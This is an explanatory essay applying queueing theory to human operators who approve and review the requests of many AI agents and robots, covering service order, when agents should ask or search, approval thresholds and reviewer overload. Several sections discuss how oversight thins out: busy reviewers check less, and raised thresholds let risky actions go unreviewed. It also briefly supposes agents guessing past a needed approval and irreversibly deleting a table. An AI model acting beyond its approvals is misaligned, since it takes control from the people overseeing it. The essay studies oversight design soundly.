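Smith's rule deals with a fixed set of requests. In a closed queue, the agent served first soon returns with another one.

Suppose twelve agents each run for exactly 9 minutes between requests. Ten of them always need a 1-minute approval, and two always need a 15-minute review.

| Service order | Approvals per hour | Reviews per hour | Agents running, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
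| Approvals first | 60 | 0 | 9 |
| First come, first served | 15 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Reviews first | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |

If the operator serves approvals first, the ten approval agents are exactly enough to fill all of the operator's time, and no review is ever handled. Queueing theorists call this *starvation*. Serving agents in order of arrival gives each agent one turn in every 40-minute round. If run and handling times are exponentially distributed, there are occasional gaps when no approval is waiting. An operator who always served approvals first, even interrupting reviews to do so, would then handle 49.9 approvals an hour and finish a review about every hour and a half.

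Hirayama (1987), in *Nonpreemptive Scheduling of a Finite-Source Queue with Two Customer Classes*, analyses this situation for exponential times and two kinds of customers with the same average run time. He proves that the service order doesn't affect the length of the operator's busy periods, only how the busy time is divided between the two kinds. If each finished request earns a reward, the best policy is a fixed ranking by reward times handling rate. In the example, reviews should go first only if one review is worth more than 15 approvals. If it is worth exactly 15, all three rows of the table are worth the same.

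*Optimal server scheduling in nonpreemptive finite-population queueing systems* (2007) shows that a server can sometimes minimize waiting costs by starving some classes, that is, by never serving them. In the example, the operator can spend 15 minutes giving 15 approvals, which release agents for 135 minutes of running in total, or doing one review, which releases one agent for 9 minutes. If the only goal is to keep agents running, the operator should never review anything. That is a good reason to choose another goal, since running an agent is useless if nobody will look at its work.

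Usually, though, the same agent asks for approvals during a task and for a review at the end. In *Optimal control of a single server in a finite-population queueing network*, Argon, Deng and Kulkarni (2016) model identical customers whose requests are of random types with fixed probabilities. They prove that the long-run mix of completed requests is the same under every service order. In the earlier mix, nine requests in ten are 20-second approvals and the tenth is a 7-minute review, so a fully busy operator handles 54 approvals and 6 reviews an hour, whichever agent goes first. Putting approvals first can't delay reviews forever, because agents waiting for a review send no approvals, so the approvals run out. Permanent starvation is therefore a danger only if some agents send mostly long requests and others mostly short ones.

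### When the order changes total output

If all agents are alike and the operator can't tell before opening a request how long it will take, the order of service affects only how the waiting is divided among agents. Serving the newest request first gives the same throughput and average wait as serving the oldest first, but a few agents wait far longer.

If the operator can recognize short requests, taking them first raises throughput as long as the operator has some idle time. Argon and colleagues explain that agents released sooner also return sooner, which leaves the operator idle less often. In their numerical tests with three types of request, they compared policies that never interrupt a job or leave the operator idle while an agent waits. Taking the shortest expected job first was the best of these policies in all 1,000 cases where each request was a single job.

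The next table shows roughly how large the effect is. It assumes ten agents, exponential run times averaging 9 minutes, and the mix of approvals and reviews above. The figures in the two shortest-first rows are approximate.

| Service order | Requests per hour | Wait for an approval (min) | Wait for a review (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 46 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Shortest first | 48 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
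| Shortest first, interrupting reviews | 53 | under 0.1 | 13 |

Sorting the line gains only about 5 per cent, because most of the delay comes from reviews that are already under way when an approval arrives. Interrupting the reviews gains much more, but only if the operator can return to a half-read change without losing any time. Most of that gain would disappear if the operator needed 20 seconds to find the place again after each interruption. A 7-minute review would be interrupted five or six times, so it would take nearly 9 minutes, and the operator could handle at most about 50 requests an hour even without a pause.

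Run time also affects which agent the operator should serve first. Courcoubetis and Varaiya (1984), in *Serving process with least thinking time maximizes resource utilization*, show that the server stays busiest when it gives priority to the customer with the shortest run time. van der Wal (1984), in *The maximization of CP-utilization in an exponential CP-terminal system*, finds that the best fixed ranking also puts customers with shorter run times first, however long each customer's jobs take. An agent that will be back in 2 minutes can give the operator work sooner than one that will be back in an hour.

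This makes sense for an expensive computer in 1984, but keeping the operator busy is not valuable in itself. If both agents need 1 minute of handling, that minute yields 2 minutes of work from one agent and 60 from the other. An operator who wants to minimize agents' idle time should prefer the agent with the long run, which is the opposite ranking.

### Putting a price on the operator's time

The comparison becomes more general if the operator's time has a price of λ per minute. An agent left blocked forever costs c per minute. If the operator handles each of its requests at once, each round of Z + S minutes costs (c + λ)S, for the delay during handling and the operator's time. The two policies cost the same per minute when

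(c + λ) × S / (Z + S) = c, or λ = c × Z/S.

The break-even price, above which it is cheaper to leave the agent blocked, is called the *Whittle index*, after the mathematician Peter Whittle, who introduced it in 1988. In the earlier example, if c is 1, the index is 9 for the approval agents and 0.6 for the review agents. For agents with equal run times, the index gives the same ranking as Smith's rule.

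*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) applies the index to robots that pass through a series of waypoints, such as delivery robots in a city. At each waypoint a robot is either working normally or stuck, and a stuck robot stays stuck until an operator helps. An operator can also steer a working robot to improve its chances of getting through a difficult spot. A robot with seven waypoints has 15 possible states, including arrival at the goal. Ten such robots have about 577 billion combinations of states, far too many to calculate the best choice for each.

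The index avoids this by treating one robot at a time:

1. Set a price for each time step of an operator's help.
2. Find the cheapest plan for this robot alone, which specifies the states in which help is worth the price.
3. Raise the price, so that help stops being worthwhile in one state after another.
4. Record the price at which each state drops out. This is the state's index.
5. During operation, look up the index of every robot's current state and send the operator to the highest one, provided it is positive.

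The method requires that a state that drops out at one price stays out at every higher price, a property called *indexability*. Dahiya and colleagues derived conditions that guarantee indexability, and found that it usually holds even when the conditions fail. Between 940 and 999 of 1,000 random examples were indexable, depending on how strongly the model discounted future costs.

Choosing among such robots is known as a *restless bandit* problem. A robot left alone keeps moving and may get stuck, whereas in the standard bandit problem a slot machine doesn't change until the gambler plays it.

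In simulations small enough to calculate the best policy, with up to four robots and two operators, the index policy's penalty was at most 1.13 times the best policy's. In larger simulations, it did better than policies that looked one or two steps ahead. The worst policy tested helped only robots that were already stuck, choosing among them at random if there were too many for the operators to help. For nine robots and one operator, looking up the indices took less than two millionths of a second, while looking two steps ahead took almost five seconds.

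No people took part. The simulated operators switched between robots without penalty, the robots were independent, and the policy had exact probabilities of success and failure for each one. The method is harder to justify if agents can get past an obstacle by themselves or withhold a request. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that no ranking computed agent by agent is optimal when agents can search for the answer while they wait. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018), the robots decide whether to join the queue.

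### What the operator has to know in advance

| Service order | What the operator must know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | When each agent stopped | Short requests wait behind long ones |
| Shortest first | Roughly how long each request will take | Long reviews wait longest |
| Priority classes | What kind of request each one is | The lower class can starve |
| Smith's rule | Handling times and delay costs | Delay costs are often guesses |
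| Ageing | Also how long each agent has waited | Gives up some throughput to limit long waits |
| Interrupting a review | Also how much of the review is left | The operator loses the thread |

Priority classes should be easy for a developer to add, since Claude Code already sends different notifications for permission prompts and finished sessions. Two classes may be enough. *Optimal Priority Assignment with Heterogeneous Waiting Costs* examines an open queue in which each customer gets a fixed class on arrival. With two classes, it is always safe to give the higher priority to every customer who is no worse than average, and under a heavy enough load, to practically all customers. In the mix of approvals and reviews, the average request takes 1 minute, so the 20-second approvals belong in the higher-priority class. However, a permission prompt for deleting a database may look like an approval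 but take as long as a review.

*Ageing* means that a request's priority rises as it waits. van Mieghem (1995) derives a version of the c-mu rule for delay costs that grow faster the longer a job waits. At each decision, the server compares the oldest job of every class, using the current cost of one more minute's delay in place of c. Suppose this cost is proportional to the time already waited. A 15-minute review then goes ahead of a 1-minute approval once it has waited 15 times as long, for example 30 minutes against 2. This prevents starvation without a separate rule.

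Delay costs are the hardest figures to obtain. In *Scheduling jobs with stochastic holding costs*, Lee and Vojnovic (2021) study a server that starts without these costs and receives random observations of them from the jobs still waiting. Their policy switches between jobs for a fixed period to estimate the costs, then relies on those estimates. A developer could learn little this way about a task that exists only once.

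Finally, even with accurate figures, the cμ rule may not pick the best agent to serve first in a closed queue. *When does the cμ rule apply to finite-population queueing systems?* (2005) finds that the rule is optimal in such queues only under certain conditions, even if the server can interrupt jobs freely.

### Telling people which robot to help

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* uses simulations to test a rule that favours requests that, once handled, let robots return to working alone sooner. With it, the robots lost less time than under standard rules and surveyed an area much faster than under first come, first served.

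The results with real operators are less clear. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had people use simulated robots to search a building for victims. The robots followed set paths on their own but sometimes failed, and the operator then had to steer them to the next waypoint. Thirty people completed each of two experiments, working for 15 minutes with each of three displays.

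The first experiment used six robots, and all failures were equally hard to fix, so the order in which the operator fixed them shouldn't have mattered. One display had no alarms, one listed every failed robot, and one showed only the oldest failure until the operator had dealt with it. With the full list, failed robots waited a total of 933 seconds over a session before the operator selected them, compared with 1,120 seconds with one alarm at a time and 1,210 with no alarms. Only the difference between the full list and no alarms was statistically significant.

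The second experiment used eight robots and four kinds of failure. Ten other people had tried the repairs beforehand, which gave a typical time for each kind. Robots that were stuck or had lost their camera image were quickest to fix, and those missing from the map took longest. One display again listed all the failures and let the operator choose. Another showed only the failure with the shortest expected repair, and a third showed only the oldest failure.

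| Average per session | Operator chooses | Shortest first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |

People resolved 8 per cent more failures with shortest first than with first come, first served, as queueing theory predicts, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). But people who chose for themselves resolved at least as many as those using shortest first. They may have picked easy repairs without being told to. They also missed the most victims and reported the most frustration, perhaps because watching the list and choosing from it distracted them from their main task, the search. People found about the same number of victims with all three displays.

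Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same data. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) emphasized that shortest first matched the best display on every measure except missed victims, where it came second, and concluded that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. Lewis and colleagues later pointed out that shortest first should have beaten free choice but didn't. They suggested that people lose time when they can't choose which robot to switch to, or when the software sends them to a distant robot whose surroundings they don't know.

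Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by measuring the distance between each robot an operator selected and the previous one. If distance were the cause, operators with a free choice should have selected robots that were closer together. The average distance did not differ significantly between free choice and either of the assigned orders, so loss of choice remains a possible explanation.

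Both single-alarm displays also hid every other request. None of the experiments tested a complete list sorted from shortest to longest repair, which would let the operator follow or ignore the recommended order. Such a list would be easy to build for coding agents.

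## When should an agent ask, and when should it keep working?

Having agents ask less often reduces both their waiting and the operator's work, whereas answering requests in a better order mostly shifts waiting from one agent to another. Developers partly control how often agents ask through the permissions and instructions they give them, so the request rate is a design choice, like the number of agents.

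### Half as many requests

In one example, ten agents each run for an average of 9 minutes between requests, and each request takes an average of 1 minute to handle. Both times are exponentially distributed. The developer then stops requiring approval for half of the steps that used to need it. If the requests this removes are a random half, the average run doubles to 18 minutes and run times stay exponential. A task that needed six handlings now needs three on average.

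| Ten agents | All requests | Half the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per hour | 49.9 | 30.4 |
| Operator busy | 83% | 51% |
| Average wait (min) | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Time blocked per task (min) | 18.1 | 5.2 |
| Tasks finished per hour | 8.3 | 10.1 |

Blocked time per task falls by more than two thirds, because the remaining requests also wait less. Output rises by only about a fifth, and the operator gets the rest of the gain as free time. With eighteen agents, the operator would again be busy 83 per cent of the time, and the agents would finish 16.7 tasks an hour.

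If only one of the ten agents halves its requests, it gains 6.5 minutes of running time an hour, and the other nine together gain 6.2 minutes. So an agent that considers only its own delay when deciding whether to ask ignores about half the idle time it causes, as well as the operator's time.

### Search, work or ask

Sometimes an agent can find the answer itself. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a coding agent building a daily sales report doesn't know which time zone defines a business day. The developer knows, but the answer to such a question may also be in the project's tests or issue history. Meanwhile, the agent can write the parts of the report that don't depend on the time zone.

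The model divides time into periods. In each period an agent can search for the missing information, do one unit of other work, or wait. It can also send the operator a question and carry on while the question is pending. The operator is available in each period with probability a and, when available, answers at most one question. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. A task is finished when the agent has the missing information and has done all the other work.

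Each period a task is unfinished costs w, and each search costs c. Sending a question costs κ for the interruption, and answering it costs η for the operator's time. A withdrawn question costs only κ. The aim is to minimize the expected total cost.

Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

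q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

The denominator is the probability that all k searches fail, either because the answer isn't there or because each search missed it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. The next search's chance falls to 21 per cent after one failure and 2 per cent after five.

For a single agent with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy has two thresholds. Before asking, the agent searches until a certain number of searches have failed, and then sends its question. After asking, it keeps searching whenever the operator is away, as long as

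q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

The expression in brackets is what a successful search saves at that point, which is the operator's time plus an average wait of 1/a periods. If w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, a success saves 3, so another search is worthwhile if it has more than a one in thirty chance of success. With the values of p and α above, the agent stops after five failures.

The threshold for asking also depends on κ, the penalty for interrupting the operator. In the same example, the agent asks at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, and after six failed searches if κ is 60. When κ is 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would after asking, because it can avoid the interruption only if it hasn't asked yet.

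### Why other work can make an agent ask sooner

One might expect an agent with plenty to do to be in less of a hurry for an answer. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can hold. Suppose w, κ and η are all 1, c is 0.1, the operator is available half the time, and a single search settles whether the answer is in the records, which is as likely as not. The expected costs are then:

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the operator is away |
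|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching, and half the time the search spares the operator a question. If the agent has other work, it can work while it waits for the answer, whereas searching takes up a period it could have spent on that work. Asking at once then becomes the better choice, even though the chance that the operator has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

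This depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If the interface makes the agent in the second row stop searching once it has asked, it should search first. Allowing withdrawal lowers the total cost but increases the operator's workload. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, adding a unit of other work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88 per cent of the settings they tried. A developer who judges agents by how rarely they ask may choose the worse ones.

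### Three tasks that can't be ranked separately

With several agents, the operator also has to choose which question to answer. Wang and colleagues use three tasks, none of which has other work left, to show how scoring each task separately, as the Whittle index does, can fail. In their example, the operator is always available, and searches and questions carry almost no penalty.

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
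|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

If only A and B are present, the operator should answer A first while B searches. The expected cost is 6.10, against 6.14 for answering B first. If C is also present, the operator should answer B first, because the expected cost is then 7.36, against 7.65 for answering A first. By the time the operator has answered B, there is a 75 per cent chance that A has found its own answer and only C is left, whereas answering A first will probably leave both B and C.

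Scoring each task separately cannot account for cases where adding a third task reverses the order of the other two. Among 3,942 random sets of three tasks, this happened in 2 per cent, and adding the third task changed which one the operator should answer first in 0.8 per cent. A simple ranking is therefore usually enough for choosing between questions, but deciding whether an agent should send a question at all is harder.

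### A price for each pair of tasks

Calculating the best decision for every possible state quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues' pairwise policy solves only small problems exactly:

1. For each task i, calculate V_i, the lowest expected cost if that task had the operator to itself.
2. For each pair, calculate V_ij, the lowest expected cost if the two tasks share the operator.
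3. Estimate the cost of the whole set as the sum of all V_i plus the sum of V_ij − V_i − V_j over all pairs.
4. In each period, choose the combination of searching, working, asking and answering with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

The difference V_ij − V_i − V_j is the extra loss from having tasks i and j share the operator. Suppose the operator is available half the time and two agents can do nothing but wait for answers, one losing 4 per period and the other losing 1. The agent losing 1 goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a loss of 2. A personal computer could prepare all 1,128 pairs of 48 tasks in 1.3 seconds.

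The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack information. Once no search can succeed, so that the operator must answer every remaining question, the policy's objective value is at most twice the optimum. The proof uses two lower bounds on the optimum, one from the agents' remaining work and one from the queue for the operator. The policy's value never exceeds the sum of these bounds, which is at most twice the larger one and therefore at most twice the optimum. There is no such general guarantee while searches can still succeed.

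### How well the policy did

Wang and colleagues compared the policy with the exact optimum on 864 invented sets of three or four tasks.

| Policy | Average cost above optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Same method, ignoring the price of sharing | 1.2% | 21% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 31% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% |

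The pairwise policy's costs were on average 18 to 31 per cent lower than those of the three simple rules in the last rows. Nearly all of that gain came from weighing search against asking for each task separately, since the policy that ignored sharing was almost as good. Accounting for sharing helped more in larger sets, reducing costs by 2.3 per cent with four tasks and 12.1 per cent with 48. The pairwise policy also needs estimates of p, α and a. When its estimate of the operator's availability was 20 percentage points too low, it did slightly worse than the policy that ignored sharing.

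Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out the tasks. Each agent had to pick the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a time limit it hadn't been told. A search returned six documents, at least five of them decoys such as drafts and superseded versions. A script played the operator and always gave the right answer. The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly and never mistook a decoy's limit for the real one.

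The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies in one. Pricing the operator's time helped mainly when the operator was available in only a quarter of periods and searching was expensive. In that setting, the pairwise policy's average cost was 40.3, compared with 46.6 both for always asking and for ignoring the price of sharing. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely from set to set. The policies made every decision about asking, so the test doesn't show that agents can judge for themselves when to ask.

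Two of the model's assumptions fit coding agents poorly. In the model, the operator answers one question per period, but a developer working through a list may answer five in a row. The model's agents also never act on a guess, but coding agents can do so whenever their permissions allow it.

### Robots that decide not to join the queue

Queueing theorists say that a customer who sees the line and doesn't join it *balks*. In 1969 the economist Pinhas Naor gave a simple rule for when to join. If being served is worth R, each minute in the queue costs C, and serving one customer takes S minutes on average, a customer who finds n others there should join if R ≥ nCS. The rule leaves out what happens to customers who balk, which matters for a robot because it may fail if it goes on without help.

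Raeissi and Farinelli therefore let robots learn when to balk. They simulated five boats that monitored water quality at 30 places. A boat could run low on battery, reach a dangerous area or be about to lose its connection. If it continued without the operator, it failed with probability 0.9, 0.4 or 0.2 respectively, and the operator had to spend extra time repairing each failure. Each boat learned by trial and error over more than 4,000 practice runs. It received less reward for joining a long queue than a short one, a small reward for getting through alone, and a penalty for failing.

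In 30 test runs, the team's idle time was up to 68 per cent lower than when every boat always joined the queue and the operator served them in order of arrival. Boats that could see the length of the queue waited 40 per cent less than boats that had learned without seeing it.

The result comes from a busy system, in which problems arose at 93 per cent of the rate at which the operator could resolve them. With a lighter load, agents would have less waiting to avoid. Raeissi and Farinelli also accept some failures, because a failure in their simulation only causes delay. Similarly, if a coding agent guesses the wrong time zone for a report, someone can correct it later, but if it wrongly guesses that it may delete a table, the deletion may be impossible to undo.

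### A threshold sets the arrival rate

A developer or company often decides in advance which actions need approval, for example those above a certain risk score. This threshold also sets the rate at which requests reach the operator. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting the percentage of actions that need approval into an expected number of cases for people to handle. If ten agents each take 100 actions an hour and 5 per cent need approval, the operator receives 50 requests an hour. At one minute per request, the operator can handle them all. If a lower threshold raised the share to 7 per cent, there would be 70 requests an hour, which is more than the operator could handle.

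Besanson (2026) ties the threshold to a deadline in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run. Each kind of action that needs approval has a *reversibility window*, the time within which someone can still undo it without the cost growing. If the expected wait for an operator is longer than the window, Besanson considers the oversight ineffective, even though a person is formally in charge. The company then has to add operators, change the rule or block the action. A request that gets no answer within the window is denied. In his example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager.

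The average wait is a weak test of this. Suppose requests arrive from outside in an open queue, and one manager needs a minute for each. The average wait reaches 10 minutes at about 54.5 requests an hour, but roughly 37 per cent of requests would then wait longer than 10 minutes if none were withdrawn. The rate has to stay near 35 an hour to keep that share to 1 per cent.

Besanson's formula is for an open queue. With the usual ten agents, only 0.7 per cent of requests wait more than 10 minutes, compared with 16 per cent in an open queue at the same utilization. The operator's absences are a greater danger, because a timeout ends the agent's run in Besanson's design. An hour-long meeting would end nearly all ten runs.

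He also argues that a company with an overloaded queue gains more from agents that anticipate the rules, and so send half as many requests, than from extra operators. For a company with one operator, his formula gives the opposite result. If the operator is busy 90 per cent of the time and needs a minute per request, halving the requests cuts the average wait from 9 minutes to 49 seconds, while adding a second operator instead cuts it to 15 seconds. Halving the requests may still be much cheaper.

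### Letting the backlog move the threshold

A threshold can change. Wang and colleagues mention that when the restaurant-booking company OpenTable is short of staff, it can adjust the rules by which its customer-service agents pass cases to people.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) works out how such a threshold should move. Tasks arrive from outside, each with a risk score between 0 and 1, and the system either handles a task automatically or sends it to a person. It should send the task to a person if the expected cost of an automatic error is at least the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra delay to the rest of the queue.

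In the simulation, an automatic error carries an average penalty of 50s² and a review carries a penalty of 2. If adding a task to the queue caused no delay, the threshold would be s = 0.2. If it caused delays with a penalty of 10, the threshold would rise to 0.49. When the software becomes less reliable, the expected penalty for an error doubles, which would lower the threshold to 0.35 if the delays stayed the same.

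In the simulation, the adjustable threshold had a 55 per cent lower cost than the best fixed one. Nearly all of this gain came from responding to the queue, since the cost of a policy that ignored changes in reliability was only 4 per cent higher than that of the best policy. The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper gives the capacity of five reviewers as 7.5 tasks a minute, but at the stated rate of 1.2 tasks each it would be only 6. The fixed threshold also sent so few tasks to people that the queue held only 0.2 tasks on average.

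Adjusting the threshold for asking can't make up for too few reviewers. If tasks too risky to automate arrive faster than people can review them, either the queue grows without limit or some tasks go through unreviewed.

Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, use the backlog to decide when to switch on a chatbot that handles customers' requests before a person sees them. Let Q be the number of requests of one type waiting for the person, r the cost of leaving one unfinished, and p̂ an optimistic estimate of the chatbot's success rate on that type. The system uses the chatbot if

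r × p̂ × Q ≥ V,

where a higher V puts more weight on saving chatbot costs. When the queue is short, requests go straight to the person. The system learns the chatbot's success rates and the person's speed as it goes, and Montanari and colleagues prove that the average extra cost per request, compared with knowing them from the start, shrinks towards zero.

In this model, the system always detects when the chatbot fails and passes the request on, so more automation doesn't lead to undetected mistakes. Wang and Rachev's model is closer to what happens with unreviewed code, because an automatic error takes effect and someone suffers the consequences.

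### The mistakes nobody asks about

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows by simulation that asking about everything can let more dangerous actions through than asking selectively, if reviewers become less reliable as requests pile up. The paper assumes this decline in reliability rather than measuring it.

However, when an agent asks less often, some mistakes go unreviewed, and measures of waiting and throughput don't capture them. Whether a request is worth sending depends on how often it catches a mistake and how serious that mistake would be. If a missed mistake takes the operator an hour to fix, one-minute approvals save the operator time when more than one in 60 prevents such a mistake. A request to delete a production database may be worth sending even if the operator approves it 9,999 times in 10,000.

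Raising the threshold when the queue is long also means that an action reviewed on a quiet morning can go unreviewed on a busy afternoon. Reviewers may raise the threshold themselves, even without a rule. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each AI draft and checks it properly only if it looks risky enough, and the longer the queue, the riskier a draft must look to be checked.

A content-moderation team with an endless stream of posts may have no alternative to lowering the standard. A developer with ten agents can let them wait instead, because the queue is closed and little is lost while an agent is blocked. Waiting is usually safer than lowering the standard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that companies set a maximum review load per person and, when requests exceed it, slow the system down, pause less important agents or add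 reviewers.

The number of reviews a system needs also depends on how well it chooses which cases to send to a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

Sending a request doesn't guarantee that anyone catches the mistake either. The same paper describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. A developer could also review a few randomly chosen actions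 each week from those that no longer need approval.

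## What happens to the queue when approved work comes back?

An operator who approves a faulty change may see it again weeks later as a bug report. Part of today's queue can therefore be work the operator has already handled.

### Feedback queues

In a *feedback queue*, some customers rejoin the line after their service ends. Takács analysed the standard version in *A Single-Server Queue with Feedback* (1963), with telephone traffic in mind. After each handling, an item returns with probability p, however often it has returned before. The average number of handlings per item is 1 + p + p² + …, or 1/(1 − p), as in the partly-open systems described earlier. If one approval in five proves wrong and comes back, an item takes 1.25 handlings on average. Takács showed that an open queue with exponential handling times reaches a steady state only if new items arrive at a rate below (1 − p)/S, where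 S is the average handling time. *Strategic Customer Behavior in an M/M/1 Feedback Queue* (2021) restates this condition. If handlings take 6 minutes on average and a fifth of items return, the operator can keep up only if fewer than eight new items arrive per hour, compared with fewer than ten if none returned.

In a closed queue, returned work takes up turns that agents would otherwise spend on new items. Suppose ten agents each run for 9 minutes on average and then need a 1-minute review of a finished item. When an approval proves wrong, an agent redoes the item and brings it back for another review. If a fifth of approvals prove wrong, the operator still handles 49.9 reviews an hour, but only about 40 items an hour stay finished, a loss that a count of requests handled would not show.

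### Short reviews and rare, long repairs

In Takács's queue, handling an item again takes no longer on average than handling it the first time. But finding and fixing a fault in approved code can take far longer than the original review, and Bartolucci and Vivo designed their model around that difference.

They treat a team as a single server with tasks arriving at random from outside, so the queue is open. People can do a task entirely by hand, which takes S_H hours on average. Alternatively, AI produces a draft at no cost in human time, and a reviewer checks it for r hours. With probability p an error gets through, and the same team then spends R more hours on average repairing the damage. The average human time per task with AI is

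S_A = r + pR.

Suppose a developer working by hand needs 1 hour per task on average, with a squared coefficient of variation (c²) of 0.25. With AI, each task takes 0.3 hours of review, and one in ten takes another 5 hours of repair. The average falls to 0.8 hours, but the mix of 18-minute and 5.3-hour tasks has a c² of about 3.5. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives these average waits:

| New tasks per hour | Wait by hand (hours) | Wait with AI (hours) |
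|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 1.1 | grows without limit | 13.2 |

When tasks arrive at a rate of 0.6 an hour, AI reduces the developer's utilization from 60 to 48 per cent, but the average wait rises by more than three quarters. The developer spends about a third of all working time on tasks that need a repair. If a new task arrives while the developer is working on one of these, it waits an average of 2.65 hours just for that task to finish.

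Bartolucci and Vivo call this combination of less work and longer waits the *variance wedge*. If U_H and U_A are the utilizations by hand and with AI, AI shortens the wait only if

(1 + c_A²)/(1 + c_H²) < (S_H/S_A)² × (1 − U_A)/(1 − U_H).

The left side measures how much more uneven the handling times become, and the right side measures how much extra unevenness the time saved can offset. At 0.6 tasks an hour, the left side is 3.6 and the right side is 2.0. The right side grows as an operator working by hand approaches full utilization, because a small time saving then shortens the queue a lot. In this example, AI gives the shorter wait above about 0.87 tasks an hour.

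The average wait is high because repairs are rare and long. If half of all tasks needed a 1-hour repair, the average human time per task would still be 0.8 hours, but at 0.6 tasks an hour the average wait would be only 0.51 hours.

In this model, the average wait either keeps falling or keeps rising as AI handles a larger share of tasks, so the wait is shortest when AI handles all of them or none. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that this holds only if tasks are alike. A developer who can tell which drafts are likely to fail could do those tasks by hand and leave the rest to AI.

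The model also adds each repair directly to the task's handling time, as if the developer had to finish it before turning to anything else. The average wait for a first review is about 1.2 hours if the repair instead goes to the back of the line, and about 1.5 hours if faults surface only weeks later. Both are shorter than 1.67 hours but longer than the wait by hand.

A developer who records only first reviews would greatly underestimate the wait. If reviews take 18 minutes and repairs are left out, the formula predicts an average wait of 2 minutes, but the true average is 100 minutes. A small sample can lead to the same error, since there is a 12 per cent chance that none of twenty tasks needs a repair. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore recommend following tasks after approval and recording all the human time they take.

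### Relieving an overloaded queue

At 1.1 tasks an hour, a developer working by hand falls further behind every hour. Sending some tasks through AI can stop the backlog from growing, but only if their share exceeds

(U_H − 1)/(U_H − U_A),

where U_H and U_A are now the developer hours needed per hour by each method. Here they are 1.1 and 0.88, so AI has to take more than 45 per cent of the tasks. Just above that share the waits are still enormous, and even sending everything through AI leaves an average wait of 13 hours. If 1.25 or more tasks arrive each hour, no share is enough.

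AI can relieve the overload only if review plus expected repair takes less human time than doing the task by hand (r + pR < S_H). With 0.3-hour reviews and 5-hour repairs, this condition fails once errors get through in more than 14 per cent of tasks. Faster drafting doesn't change the result, because drafting already takes no human time.

The condition also depends on whose time is counted. If another team does the repairs, the developer's queue may recover while the other team's grows. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that this makes AI look cheaper than it is.

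### Busy reviewers check less

So far each review has taken a fixed time. Bartolucci and Vivo also consider a reviewer who glances at a draft, estimates the probability π that it contains an error, and then decides how long to check it. Each hour of checking has a price θ, which reflects the delay to everything else in the queue. An escaped error costs K. Checking for r hours multiplies the remaining risk by e^(−κr), where κ measures the reviewer's skill. The reviewer chooses r to minimize

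θr + Kπe^(−κr).

Checking is worthwhile as long as another minute prevents more expected loss than it costs in delay. The reviewer should therefore skip any draft whose risk is below θ/(κK), and check a riskier one for

r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

hours. Each checked draft then leaves with the same remaining risk, θ/(κK), however risky it was at first.

For example, let K be 10 and κ be 2, so that half an hour of checking removes 63 per cent of the risk.

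| Price of a reviewer's hour | Lowest risk worth checking | Time spent on a draft with a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42 minutes |
| 2 | 10% | 21 minutes |
| 4 | 20% | none |

A longer queue raises the price of an hour of the reviewer's time, so the reviewer checks fewer drafts and spends less time on each. Checking also adds to the queue, so Bartolucci and Vivo look for a price at which the queue and the amount of checking are consistent. In one of their examples, drafts become riskier overall while the number arriving stays the same. Repairs and reviews then take more time, the price of an hour triples, and the lowest risk worth checking rises from 11 to 33 per cent.

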